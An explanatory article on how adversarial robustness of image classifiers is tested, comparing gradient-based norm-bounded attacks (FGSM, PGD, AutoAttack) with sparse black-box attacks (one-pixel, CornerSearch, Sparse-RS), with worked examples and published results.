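# Sparse black-box attacks and gradient-based norm-bounded attacks as tests of adversarial robustness

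## What does a robustness test measure?

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a machine-learning model keeps giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its inputs to make it fail. Researchers have studied it mostly on image classifiers, which compute a score for each class on a fixed list and predict the class with the highest score. To test a classifier, an evaluator takes images it classifies correctly, searches for alterations that make it misclassify them, and counts the images for which the search finds none. The search procedure is called an attack. A sparse black-box attack changes a handful of pixels, each by any amount, and uses only the model's outputs. A gradient-based norm-bounded attack shifts every value in the image by a tiny amount and uses the model's internals to choose the direction of each shift.

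The US standards institute NIST (2025) traces the subject to 2004, when researchers showed how to fool spam filters, and to 2013, when two groups independently used gradients to fool neural networks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, then shifted every value in a photograph by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. The eye cannot see the difference, but the network's answer changed. They explain this by considering a score that is a weighted sum of n input values, with weights of average magnitude m. Shifting each value by ε in the direction that raises the sum raises it by εmn in total, so with thousands of inputs, many invisible shifts add up to a large change in the score.

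Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, went to the other extreme and altered a single pixel in each image. They chose the pixel and its new colour using only the network's output probabilities. The images came from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes. On each of three networks, changing one pixel made the network misclassify more than a fifth of the images.

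Both results are adversarial examples, which are inputs altered within stated limits so that the model gets them wrong. The limits are the most important part of that definition.

### What the attacker may change

An attacker who can change an image without limit can fool any classifier, so a claim of robustness needs a threat model. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) divide the threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and argue that a robustness claim without one is either impossible to refute or trivially false. The goal may be a particular wrong label (a targeted attack) or any wrong label (an untargeted attack). An untargeted attack succeeds when the margin, which is the correct class's score minus the highest other score, is negative.

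Capabilities usually take the form of an allowed set, meaning all the valid images within some distance of the original. Write δ for the list of differences between the altered image and the original, one entry per colour value, with values scaled to run from 0 to 1. Four measures of the size of δ are in common use:

- L0 is the number of entries that differ from zero.
- L1 is the sum of the absolute differences.
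- L2 is the square root of the sum of the squared differences, which is ordinary straight-line distance.
- L-infinity is the largest single absolute difference.

L1 and L2 are cases of one formula, the p-norm, which Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, give as

$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

and L-infinity is what the formula tends to as p grows. (L0 keeps the name of a norm by courtesy: doubling every change doubles the other three measures and leaves the count where it was.) An L0 budget, k, lets the attacker change a few places strongly. An L-infinity budget, epsilon, lets the attacker change every place slightly. L1 and L2 permit a mixture, and Kotyan and Vargas (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness Assessment*, object to them for that reason. A cap on the total says nothing about where the change goes, and they built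 an image with a low total that no human could recognise.

Two papers can both report "L0 = 20" but allow attacks of quite different strength, because some authors count changed pixels and others count changed colour values. A colour pixel holds three values, for red, green and blue, so a 32 by 32 CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels but 3,072 values. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel as changed if any of its three values differs, so a budget of 20 permits up to 60 changed values. If single values are counted instead, the same budget permits changes to at most 20 pixels, usually with only one colour altered in each.

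The allowed sets also have different shapes. Su and colleagues illustrate this with an image of three grey pixels, which is a point in three-dimensional space. A one-pixel attacker may move along three perpendicular lines through that point, all the way to the edge of the permitted range, and a two-pixel attacker may move across three planes. An L-infinity attacker may move anywhere in a small solid box around the point. The box is convex, so the average of two permitted changes is also permitted. The set of three lines is not convex, because averaging a change to one pixel with a change to another alters two pixels. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, a 2026 paper on sparse attacks, gives two reasons why the gradient tools built for L2 and L-infinity have no direct counterpart for pixel budgets: the allowed set is not convex, and a single permitted pixel change is not small.

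### What the attacker can see

Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the model, with three main levels. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which measure how fast a score or loss changes as each input value changes. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs, which are a score for every class in a score-based attack and only the predicted label in a decision-based attack. Labels carry much less information than scores, and *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports that decision-based attacks require up to tens of thousands of queries. A query is normally one evaluation of the model on one input, though some authors also count the backward pass that computes a gradient.

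Whether an adversarial example exists depends on the model, the image and the allowed set. The attacker's access to the model affects only the chance of finding the example. A white-box attacker can always ignore the gradients and run a black-box method, which is why Carlini and colleagues hold that robustness to white-box attackers implies robustness to black-box ones, and not the reverse. The implication holds for attackers who search as well as their knowledge allows, but it can fail for particular attack programs, because a gradient method can get stuck where a random search does not.

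"Sparse" describes the set of allowed perturbations, and "black-box" describes how the attack searches that set. These properties are separate, since white-box sparse attacks and black-box L-infinity attacks both exist. Comparing a sparse black-box attack with a gradient-based L-infinity attack changes both properties at once, so a difference in the results could come from either.

### Why a failed search proves little

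The usual summary figure is robust accuracy. In *RobustBench*, the standard public ranking of robust image classifiers, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) define it as the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every change in the allowed set. This is very hard to compute because the allowed set is usually enormous. Even the smallest sparse budget, one pixel of an 8-bit CIFAR-10 image, allows 1,024 positions and about 16.8 million colours, or some 17 billion altered images. A machine that evaluates 10,000 images a second would need about 20 days to check them all for one test image. With 20 pixels, there are more than 10^41 ways just to choose the positions. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 gives each of 3,072 values 17 possible settings, or about 10^3780 images. A general shortcut is unlikely, since Croce and colleagues note that the exact calculation for norm-bounded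 sets is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer.

Evaluators therefore run an attack and count how many images it causes the model to misclassify. Suppose a model classifies 950 of 1,000 test images correctly, and an attack finds altered versions of 400 of those that the model gets wrong. Anyone can confirm these errors by feeding the altered images to the model. Some of the other 550 images may have adversarial examples that the attack missed, so the true robust accuracy is at most 55% and could be a good deal lower. An attack can only give an upper bound, but a lower bound requires a certificate, which is a guarantee that no change within the budget alters the prediction.

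The same run can yield several success rates. Dividing 400 by the 950 attacked images gives 42%. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of gradient attacks, defines robust accuracy as one minus the success rate. This counts the 50 original mistakes as successes and gives a success rate of 45%. Kotyan and Vargas call the success rate "adversarial accuracy", so a higher adversarial accuracy means a less robust model.

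The upper bound can be loose. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) re-tested more than 50 published models with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks run one after another. The standard version lowered the reported robust accuracy by more than 10% for 13 models, and a version that uses slightly more computation lowered it in all but one case. The models were unchanged since publication, so the drops came from the change in attacks. NIST describes the field as having a history of defences that looked sound against weak attacks and failed against stronger ones.

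Plain random testing is weaker still. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, a system fails once in a billion random trials, so a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure. Black-box attacks search more efficiently, but *Contract And Conquer* (2026) points out that the known ones have no guarantee of success either. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) observes that a high robust accuracy may reflect a strong defence or a weak attack, and an evaluator cannot tell which from the figure alone. The practical remedy is to run several different attacks and count an image as broken if any of them breaks it, so that each added attack either lowers the robust accuracy or leaves it unchanged.

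All of this assumes a budget fixed in advance, but Cinà and colleagues distinguish fixed-budget attacks from minimum-norm attacks. A fixed-budget attack searches the allowed set for the perturbation that causes the worst error, and gives one number for that budget. A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest change that flips the prediction. The distance it finds for each image is an upper bound on the true minimum. The share of images whose distance exceeds a given budget estimates robust accuracy at that budget, so the distances give a curve of robust accuracy across budgets. The curves of two models can cross, in which case their ranking depends on the budget. When Scionis and colleagues varied the L2 budget on CIFAR-10, 17 of 20 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking.

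### Two changes of the same size

One way to alter a CIFAR-10 image is to shift all 3,072 of its values by 8/255, the usual L-infinity budget for this dataset. Another is to change a single pixel of the same original image from black to white.

| Measure | Every value shifted by 8/255 | One pixel flipped from black to white |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels changed | 1,024 | 1 |
| Colour values changed | 3,072 | 3 |
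| L1 | about 96 | 3 |
| L2 | about 1.74 | about 1.73 |
| L-infinity | about 0.031 | 1 |

The flipped pixel and the faint shift are the same size in L2 to within half a percent, but they differ widely by the other measures. The flipped pixel exceeds the L-infinity budget by a factor of about 32, and the faint shift changes 1,024 pixels where the sparse attacker may change only one, so neither change is allowed under the other's limit. Both exceed the customary CIFAR-10 L2 budget of 0.5 more than threefold, while the customary L1 budget of 12 excludes the faint shift but would allow four flipped pixels. These two budgets therefore do not settle which change is smaller.

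The two allowed sets overlap only slightly, in changes that affect few pixels and alter each one faintly. With a budget of 20 pixels, the largest change that also stays within 8/255 has an L2 size of about 0.24, compared with 1.74 for the largest L-infinity change and up to 7.7 for 20 flipped pixels. An adversarial example in the overlap would break the model under both threat models, while an example in only one set would show a failure under that threat model alone. This is why *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns against directly comparing success rates across threat models.

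Comparing the two kinds of attack therefore raises two questions that need different experiments. The first is which method searches better within a single allowed set. If both methods get the same images, the same budget and comparable computing effort, each result is an upper bound on the same unknown number, so the lower result is closer to the true value. The second question is whether a result for one allowed set is evidence about the other. Logic alone can't answer this, because a model could in principle resist every faint change and still be fooled by a change to a single pixel, or the reverse. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) states that networks vulnerable to the usual attacks may not be vulnerable to one-pixel attacks, and vice versa. Finding out whether real models behave this way, and how often, requires testing the same models under both budgets.

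## How do gradient-based norm-bounded attacks work?

Training adjusts a classifier's weights to lower a loss, a number that is small when the model gives the correct class a high probability. The loss is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of that probability. An attacker who has the weights can instead hold them fixed and change the image to raise the loss. One backward pass through the network gives the slope of the loss with respect to every value in the image.

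### One step: the fast gradient sign method

Write L(x) for the loss at image x, and g_i for its slope with respect to the i-th value. For a small change δ, the loss behaves almost like a weighted sum:

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

An L-infinity budget limits each δ_i separately to the range from −ε to +ε, so the attacker can choose each one without regard to the others. The term g_i δ_i is largest when δ_i has the same sign as g_i and the full size ε, and it then contributes ε|g_i|. The best change is therefore

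$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$$

and the loss should rise by ε times the sum of the |g_i|. Only the signs matter. A value with a tiny slope still moves the full distance, because moving it uses up nothing that another value could have used. Under an L2 budget the values share one allowance, and the best step is proportional to the gradient itself, with most of the change going where the slope is steepest.

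Goodfellow and colleagues named this step the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). They also explained that random noise of the same size changes the loss much less because its effects mostly cancel. If the loss had a slope of the same magnitude for each of the 3,072 input values in a CIFAR-10 image, random signs would typically move the loss only about 1/55 as far as the correct signs, since the square root of 3,072 is about 55.

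On MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised the error rate of a simple linear classifier to 99.9% and that of a deeper network to 89.4%. The formula is exact for a logistic regression model that separates 3s from 7s, because the model's score is a weighted sum. The attack raised that model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

For a deep network the formula is only an approximation, and sometimes a poor one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) measured how networks behave along the line from an image to its FGSM version, and found more non-linearity there than along random directions. The paper argues that this refutes Goodfellow and colleagues' view that adversarial examples arise because networks are too linear. It also means that the slope an attacker measures at the original image may no longer be accurate by the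 end of the step.

### Many small steps: projected gradient descent

The remedy is to take shorter steps and recompute the gradient after each one. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made this method, projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack.

1. Start from a random point in the allowed set around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient there and move every value by a step size α in the direction of its sign.
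3. If the result lies outside the allowed set, replace it with the nearest permitted image. This is the projection.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times, then restart from new random points if the computing budget allows. One success in any run breaks the image.

In symbols, with Π for the projection,

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t))\big)$$

A made-up input with three values shows the mechanics. Let the original be (0.50, 0.30, 0.95), with ε = 0.10 and α = 0.06, and let the model's margin be

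$$m = 1.75 - x_1 - x_3 - 10\,(x_1 - 0.55)\,x_2$$

The attacker uses −m as the loss and succeeds when m falls below zero. Under the budget, x₁ can range from 0.40 to 0.60 and x₂ from 0.20 to 0.40, but x₃ can range only from 0.85 to 1.00 because no value may exceed 1.

| Stage | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Margin | Gradient signs at this point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.450 | +, −, + |
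| Random start | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.399 | +, −, + |
| After step 1 | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.99 | 0.099 | +, +, + |
| Step 2 before projection | 0.64 | 0.33 | 1.05 | not allowed | |
| After step 2 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 1.00 | −0.015 | |
| FGSM from the original | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.050 | |

Lowering x₂ helps the attacker only while x₁ is below 0.55. The first PGD step moves x₁ past 0.55, which flips the sign of the gradient for x₂, so the second step raises x₂. FGSM uses the gradient at the original image, so it lowers x₂ by the full amount allowed, and the model still answers correctly.

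The L-infinity set suits this procedure. Each value has its own upper and lower limit, so the projection only has to clip any value outside that range to the nearest limit. The set is also convex, so the search can move gradually from any permitted image to any other without leaving the set. Because α is small, each new gradient is a fairly reliable guide to the next step.

PGD could still get stuck at one of the many lower peaks in a deep network's loss. Mądry and colleagues tested for this by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended far apart, but at nearly the same loss. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The conjecture does not cover other kinds of attack.

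More steps and restarts can make an attack stronger. Their robust CIFAR-10 model classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, but its accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with seven steps, and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. Their MNIST model's accuracy was 93.2% under PGD with 40 steps and 89.3% with 100 steps and 20 restarts.

Those models owed their robustness to the attack itself. In adversarial training, PGD alters each batch of training images, and the training procedure then adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss on the altered images:

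$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here S is the allowed set and y the correct label. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training.

PGD is still used routinely. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025) applied it to the images given to LLaVA-1.5-13B and Llama 3.2 Vision, two models that answer questions about images, and lowered the accuracy of both.

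### AutoAttack: four attacks that fail in different places

Poorly chosen settings for PGD can make a model look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein traced many of PGD's failures to two settings, the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss, and built AutoAttack so that users don't have to choose settings.

Its first member, APGD, is PGD with an automatic step size. It starts with steps of 2ε, wide enough to cross the whole allowed range, and checks progress after 22, 41 and 57 of 100 steps, then at shorter intervals. If fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled, it halves the step size and resumes from the best image so far. Each step also keeps a little of the previous one as momentum.

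Better steps don't help if the gradient is zero, which can happen with cross-entropy because its slope shrinks as the model's probability for the correct class approaches 1. Suppose there are two classes and the correct class's score is higher by 2. Its probability is then about 0.88, and the gradient is usable. Multiplying all the model's scores by 100 leaves every prediction the same, but the probability now differs from 1 by about 10⁻⁸⁷. Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds that difference to zero, so PGD has no direction to follow.

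The second member therefore runs APGD on a different loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), where logits are the model's raw scores z:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

The top of the fraction is the margin, and the bottom is the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Scores of 5, 3 and 1 give −2/4, or −0.5, and scores of 500, 300 and 100 give the same value. AutoAttack uses a targeted version that tries the nine most likely wrong classes in turn.

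FAB, the third member, is a minimum-norm attack. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, start from the same straight-line approximation as FGSM. If a change of size ε can shift the margin by at most ε times the sum of the absolute slopes (here the slopes of the margin), then the boundary where the prediction changes lies at a distance of roughly

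$$d_\infty = \frac{\text{margin}}{\sum_i |\text{slope}_i|}$$

FAB computes this for every rival class, or for one chosen class in the targeted version. It then moves to a point on the estimated boundary, biased towards the original image. Once it has a misclassified image, it moves a tenth of the way back to the original and repeats the process, searching along the boundary for closer points. It needs no step size, and rescaling the scores does not affect it.

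All three of these attacks depend on gradients, and the fourth does not.

### Square Attack: a dense change without gradients

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses only the scores that the model returns. The L-infinity version first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, shifting each colour in each stripe by +ε or −ε at random. Then it repeatedly picks a square at a random position and, separately for each colour, sets all the values inside to ε above their originals or all to ε below, clipping any that leave the valid range. After each change, it evaluates the model once and keeps the change only if the margin has fallen. The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. In the main experiments on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they began at 5% of the image's area, or about 50 by 50 pixels in a 224 by 224 image.

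Setting every value to one of its two limits matches the FGSM derivation, in which the best change always lies at a corner of the box. The squares exploit the small filters that convolutional networks slide across an image to process it. A solid block of changed pixels completely fills more of these filters than scattered pixels or a long strip. On one ordinary ImageNet network, scattered changes with independent signs needed an average of 401 queries, while squares with one sign per colour needed 73.

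An L2 version must keep the total change across the image within a limit, so it removes the change from one window and uses the freed amount to change another.

Each trial in the L-infinity version of Square Attack alters one patch, so a single update may be sparse, but the final change is dense because the initial stripes already cover the whole image. Square Attack is therefore dense and black-box, PGD is dense and white-box, and Su and colleagues' one-pixel attack is sparse and black-box. σ-zero, the main attack that Scionis and colleagues use for L0 budgets, is sparse and uses gradients, which makes it white-box.

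PGD and Square Attack can search the same set of allowed perturbations, so comparing them tests only the search method. Andriushchenko and colleagues compared them on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST model, with an L2 budget of 2.5. PGD with 100 restarts left 36.0% robust accuracy, while a single run of Square Attack left 2.4%. The model had gradient masking, meaning that its gradients did not lead to adversarial examples that existed. A black-box attack can therefore outperform a gradient-based one by a wide margin without relying on sparse perturbations.

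### What the four attacks found in 2020

Croce and Hein re-tested published defences and recorded how well each attack in their ensemble did alone. The table gives robust accuracy in percent for five of these defences, all published between 2018 and 2020. The defence by Mądry's group is an MNIST model, and the other four are CIFAR-10 models.

| Defence | No attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Originally reported |
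|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon | 89.69 | 61.74 | 59.54 | 60.12 | 66.63 | 59.53 | 62.5 |
| Atzmon | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
| Chan | 93.79 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 | 15.5 |
| Xiao | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |
| Mądry | 98.53 | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 | 88.50 | 89.62 |

On Carmon's model, a typical case, the gradient attacks agree closely and Square Attack is about seven points behind them. The other models show why the ensemble needs varied attacks. Cross-entropy gradients almost vanish on Atzmon's model, and APGD with that loss finds almost no adversarial examples, while APGD with the DLR loss halves the accuracy. On Xiao's model, FAB fails on every image and Square Attack does best. Square Attack was also the strongest member on all nine MNIST models in the study. APGD with the DLR loss was the most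 reliable member, never more than 12 points behind the best, while each of the other three fell at least 59 points behind on some model.

The combined attack cut the reported robust accuracy of eight of the 49 deterministic defences in the study by more than 30 points. Several defences that had claimed the best results at the time were weaker than Mądry and colleagues' original adversarial training. The most robust models were mostly refinements of that method.

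### How evaluators test models now

AutoAttack became the standard through RobustBench, where Croce and colleagues run it themselves on every submitted model. Its attacks run in sequence, each only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. The usual budget is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

RobustBench excludes models whose gradients are mostly zero, models that behave randomly, and models that run an optimisation loop while classifying. These features tend to defeat standard attacks without making the model more robust, so a fixed test would overestimate its robustness. AutoAttack also flags results that look unreliable. RobustBench invites adaptive attacks, which an evaluator designs for one particular defence, especially in those cases, and its leaderboard shows the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found.

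Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compiled the scores of 186 RobustBench models, the newest of them from 2024.

| Leaderboard | Models | Mean robust accuracy | Best robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 53.4% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 76.4% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 32.1% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 46.7% | 62.12% |

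Progress on the first of these has been steady. Mądry's CIFAR-10 model had 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the leading entry in March 2021 had 66.56%. The current leader classifies 93.6% of images correctly without an attack, but an attack still makes it misclassify almost a fifth of the images that it would otherwise get right. The best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5% on unaltered images.

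Papers in 2026 mostly follow similar evaluation routines. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports results under FGSM, PGD with 20 and 100 steps, an attack based on Carlini and Wagner's loss, and AutoAttack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) omits FAB as too weak to matter for its models and uses a quarter of the test images. Its scores are about half a point higher than RobustBench's, so small differences between scores from different papers mean little.

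Newer proposals test the attacks as well as the models. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes AttackBench, which gives each gradient attack the same number of forward and backward passes and ranks it by how close it comes to the best result from all the attacks combined. Scionis and colleagues build on this with ensembles of minimum-norm attacks, in versions that use 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes. They tested the ensembles on 13 defences not used to build them. Averaged over the full range of perturbation budgets, the 12,000-pass version matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 defences under L2 and on 10 under L-infinity.

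The L-infinity gains are small. AutoAttack already scored between 98.3% and 99.7% on those 13 models, on an index where 100% means equalling the best result of the whole pool of attacks. But all the attacks in the pool follow gradients, so the new ensembles have no gradient-free attack like Square Attack for cases where gradients are misleading. The ensembles do cover L0 budgets, for which RobustBench has no leaderboard and AutoAttack has no standard version.

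## How do sparse black-box attacks choose what to change?

Under an L0 budget of k pixels, the attacker has to choose k positions and a new colour for each. A black-box attacker has no gradient to guide either choice and cannot try every combination. Every sparse black-box attack therefore restricts its search, and it will miss any adversarial example outside the space it searches.

### The one-pixel attack

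Su and colleagues usually change only one pixel, but it can be anywhere in the image and take any colour. Five numbers describe each candidate change, two for the pixel's coordinates and three for its amounts of red, green and blue. The attack improves its candidates by differential evolution, a general method for optimising a function without using its gradient.

1. Create 400 candidates with random positions and random colours.
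2. For each candidate, the parent, pick three candidates a, b and c at random and combine them into a child, a + 0.5(b − c).
3. Apply the child to the image and query the model. The child replaces its parent if it gives the correct class a lower probability or, in a targeted attack, if it gives the chosen wrong class a higher one.
4. Repeat for up to 100 generations, stopping early if the probability passes a set threshold.

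(The paper prints a plus sign between b and c. The standard formula, which it says it uses, has a minus.)

Suppose a is (10, 12, 200, 30, 90), b is (20, 8, 100, 250, 40) and c is (14, 16, 60, 50, 140). Adding half the difference between b and c, (3, −4, 20, 100, −50), to a gives a child with the colour (220, 130, 40) at position (13, 8). These differences are large while the candidates are scattered, so the search takes large steps. As the candidates gather around a few good pixels, the differences shrink and the search becomes finer. Each child is compared only with its own parent, so one early success can't take over the whole population.

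Su and colleagues attacked three kinds of network on two versions of CIFAR-10. The table gives the share of images for which changing one pixel caused a misclassification, along with the result of trying random pixels in random colours.

| Network | Original test images | Kaggle's altered images | Kaggle's images, random tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-convolutional network | 22.60% | 68.71% | 49.70% |
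| Network in Network | 35.20% | 72.85% | 41.72% |
| VGG16 | 31.40% | 63.53% | 15.57% |

The first column is the one to compare with other attacks. On the original CIFAR-10 test set, Su and colleagues attacked only images that the network classified correctly. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* follows the same rule. The data-science site Kaggle distributes a version of CIFAR-10 that includes rotated, blurred and otherwise degraded copies, on which the networks were less accurate and less confident. For that version, Su and colleagues also attacked images that the network already got wrong, treating its prediction as the correct label.

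Sources cite different summary figures for CIFAR-10 because the paper went through several versions. The three Kaggle rates in the table average 68.36%, the figure in that version's abstract. *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023) quotes 71.66% for Network in Network, which would lower the average to 67.97%, a figure that is also often cited. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) quotes 70.97%, presumably from the first version. The average for the original CIFAR-10 test images is about 30%, so citing "about 70%" for them more than doubles the result.

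On ImageNet, the attack changed the prediction of AlexNet, an early image classifier, for 16.04% of 150 photographs. Su and colleagues used the same number of candidates as for smaller images, although the ImageNet images have 50 times as many pixels, so a longer search might have succeeded on more photographs.

It is hard to say how much differential evolution adds. It beat random tries on all three networks, by 48 points on VGG16. But the paper says in one place that random search had 100 tries per image, and in another that both methods had 80,000 evaluations. If random search had only 100 tries, the comparison unfairly favors differential evolution. Either way, random tries succeeded on between 40% and 50% of the Kaggle images on two networks, so pixels that can change the answer must be common there.

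A longer list lets the attack change more pixels. Changing three pixels instead of one raised the success rate on the all-convolutional network from 68.71% to 86.53% on Kaggle's images. But 50 pixels would need 250 numbers, and *Query Efficient Decision Based Sparse Attacks Against Black-Box Deep Learning Models* (Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2022) argues that the number of queries grows rapidly with both the image size and the number of pixels changed. Later attacks instead choose from fewer colours.

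### CornerSearch: eight colours at every pixel

*Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2019) considers only eight colours for a changed pixel: black, white, red, green, blue, yellow, magenta and cyan. These are the corners of the RGB colour cube, where each channel is at its minimum or maximum. Restricting the choice to these colours reduces the possible one-pixel changes to a CIFAR-10 image from about 17 billion to 8,192, few enough to try them all. It relies on the same assumption as Square Attack, that the most damaging value is usually an extreme one.

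Their attack, CornerSearch, first tries all 8,192 changes separately and stops if any of them changes the label. Otherwise it ranks them. For each wrong class it sorts the changes by how far they raise that class's score relative to the correct one, and it makes one more ranking for wrong classes in general. Then it builds combinations. To change up to k pixels it draws k entries from the top N of a ranking, where the entry in place i has probability

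$$P(i) = \frac{2N - 2i + 1}{N^2}$$

With N = 100, each draw picks the top entry with probability 1.99% and the hundredth with probability 0.01%. CornerSearch tests 1,000 such combinations from each ranking at k = 2, then at k = 3, and so on until one succeeds or k reaches a cap. Because it starts with small k, it searches for the fewest pixels that suffice, whereas the one-pixel attack uses a fixed number.

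No combination depends on the result of an earlier one, so the model can process them in large batches and the search can't get stuck. But the ranking measures each pixel alone. Two pixels that have no effect separately but change the label together will both rank low, and the attack will probably never try them as a pair.

On CIFAR-10, CornerSearch made a Network in Network model misclassify 99.56% of the images it had originally classified correctly, with a median of two changed pixels. Su and colleagues found that changing one pixel was enough for about a third of images on the same type of model, which is consistent with this result. On MNIST, the median was seven pixels. Croce and Hein also tested the attack on 89 photographs from an ImageNet subset with nine broad classes. It succeeded on 93.26% of them, with a median of 50 changed pixels out of 50,176. At that size, the first stage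 alone takes about 400,000 queries per photograph.

Pixels in corner colours stand out, so Croce and Hein made a second version of the attack that can only brighten or darken a pixel, in proportion to how much the colours vary around it. A pixel in a clear sky, or on a straight horizontal or vertical edge, can hardly change. The changes become very hard to see, but the attack needs more pixels and succeeds on only 50–70% of images against ordinary models.

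### Sparse-RS: swapping pixels in and out

*Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2022) keeps the eight corner colours but drops the ranking. The attack always changes a full set of k pixels and uses random search to look for a better set, so it evaluates each pixel together with the others.

1. Choose k pixels at random and give each a random corner colour. Query the model and record the margin.
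2. Choose some of the changed pixels at random and restore their original colours. Choose the same number of unchanged pixels and give each a random corner colour. Leave the other changed pixels as they are.
3. Query the model. If the margin is lower than the best so far, keep the new set. Otherwise go back to the old one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the margin is negative or the queries run out.

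The number of pixels in each swap is a share α of k, rounded to the nearest whole number, with a minimum of one. For untargeted attacks on ImageNet with a limit of 10,000 queries, α starts at 0.15 and falls in eight stages to 0.015, with the first cuts after 50, 200 and 500 queries. At k = 150, the attack starts by swapping about 22 pixels at a time and ends by swapping two.

When k = 3, each of these shares rounds to one pixel. The following trace uses invented margins for a 32 by 32 image whose margin is 2.0 before the attack.

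| Query | Restored | Newly changed | Margin | Decision | Changed pixels afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 1.4 | | (4, 9) red, (17, 22) white, (28, 3) blue |
| Iteration 1 | (28, 3) | (12, 15) yellow | 0.9 | keep | (4, 9) red, (17, 22) white, (12, 15) yellow |
| Iteration 2 | (4, 9) | (30, 30) black | 1.1 | reject | (4, 9) red, (17, 22) white, (12, 15) yellow |
| Iteration 3 | (17, 22) | (11, 16) cyan | −0.2 | keep, stop | (4, 9) red, (12, 15) yellow, (11, 16) cyan |

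The set tried in the second iteration has a margin well below the original 2.0, but the attack discards it because it is worse than the best set so far. The trace also shows that a changed pixel keeps its new colour for as long as it stays in the set. If (4, 9) would work better in green, the attack has to restore its original colour in one swap and happen to pick it again, in green, in a later one.

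The attack works better when the share shrinks than when it stays fixed. When Croce and colleagues kept the share small throughout, the attack still succeeded on most images but typically needed more queries. When they kept it large, the attack failed more often because each new set retained too little of what had already worked.

Random swaps look wasteful, and a calculation in the same paper explains why they need not be. Take an image of d pixels, each black or white, and a model whose score is a weighted sum, so that flipping a given pixel always changes the margin by the same amount. Call the m most damaging pixels good. If i of the k changed pixels are good, a one-pixel swap adds another when it removes one of the k − i others and brings in one of the m − i good pixels still unused. The chance of the first is (k − i)/k and the chance of the second is (m − i)/(d − k). The expected wait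 is one divided by the product, and adding up the waits gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{queries}] = (d-k)\,k\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\frac{1}{(k-i)(m-i)}$$

With 1,024 pixels and k = 10, random swapping takes about 320 queries on average to find ten pixels from among the best 100, and about 15,700 to find exactly the best ten. Measuring every pixel separately would take about 1,024 queries, so random swapping needs fewer queries only if a good set is enough. The formula is a rough guide at most, because neural networks are not weighted sums.

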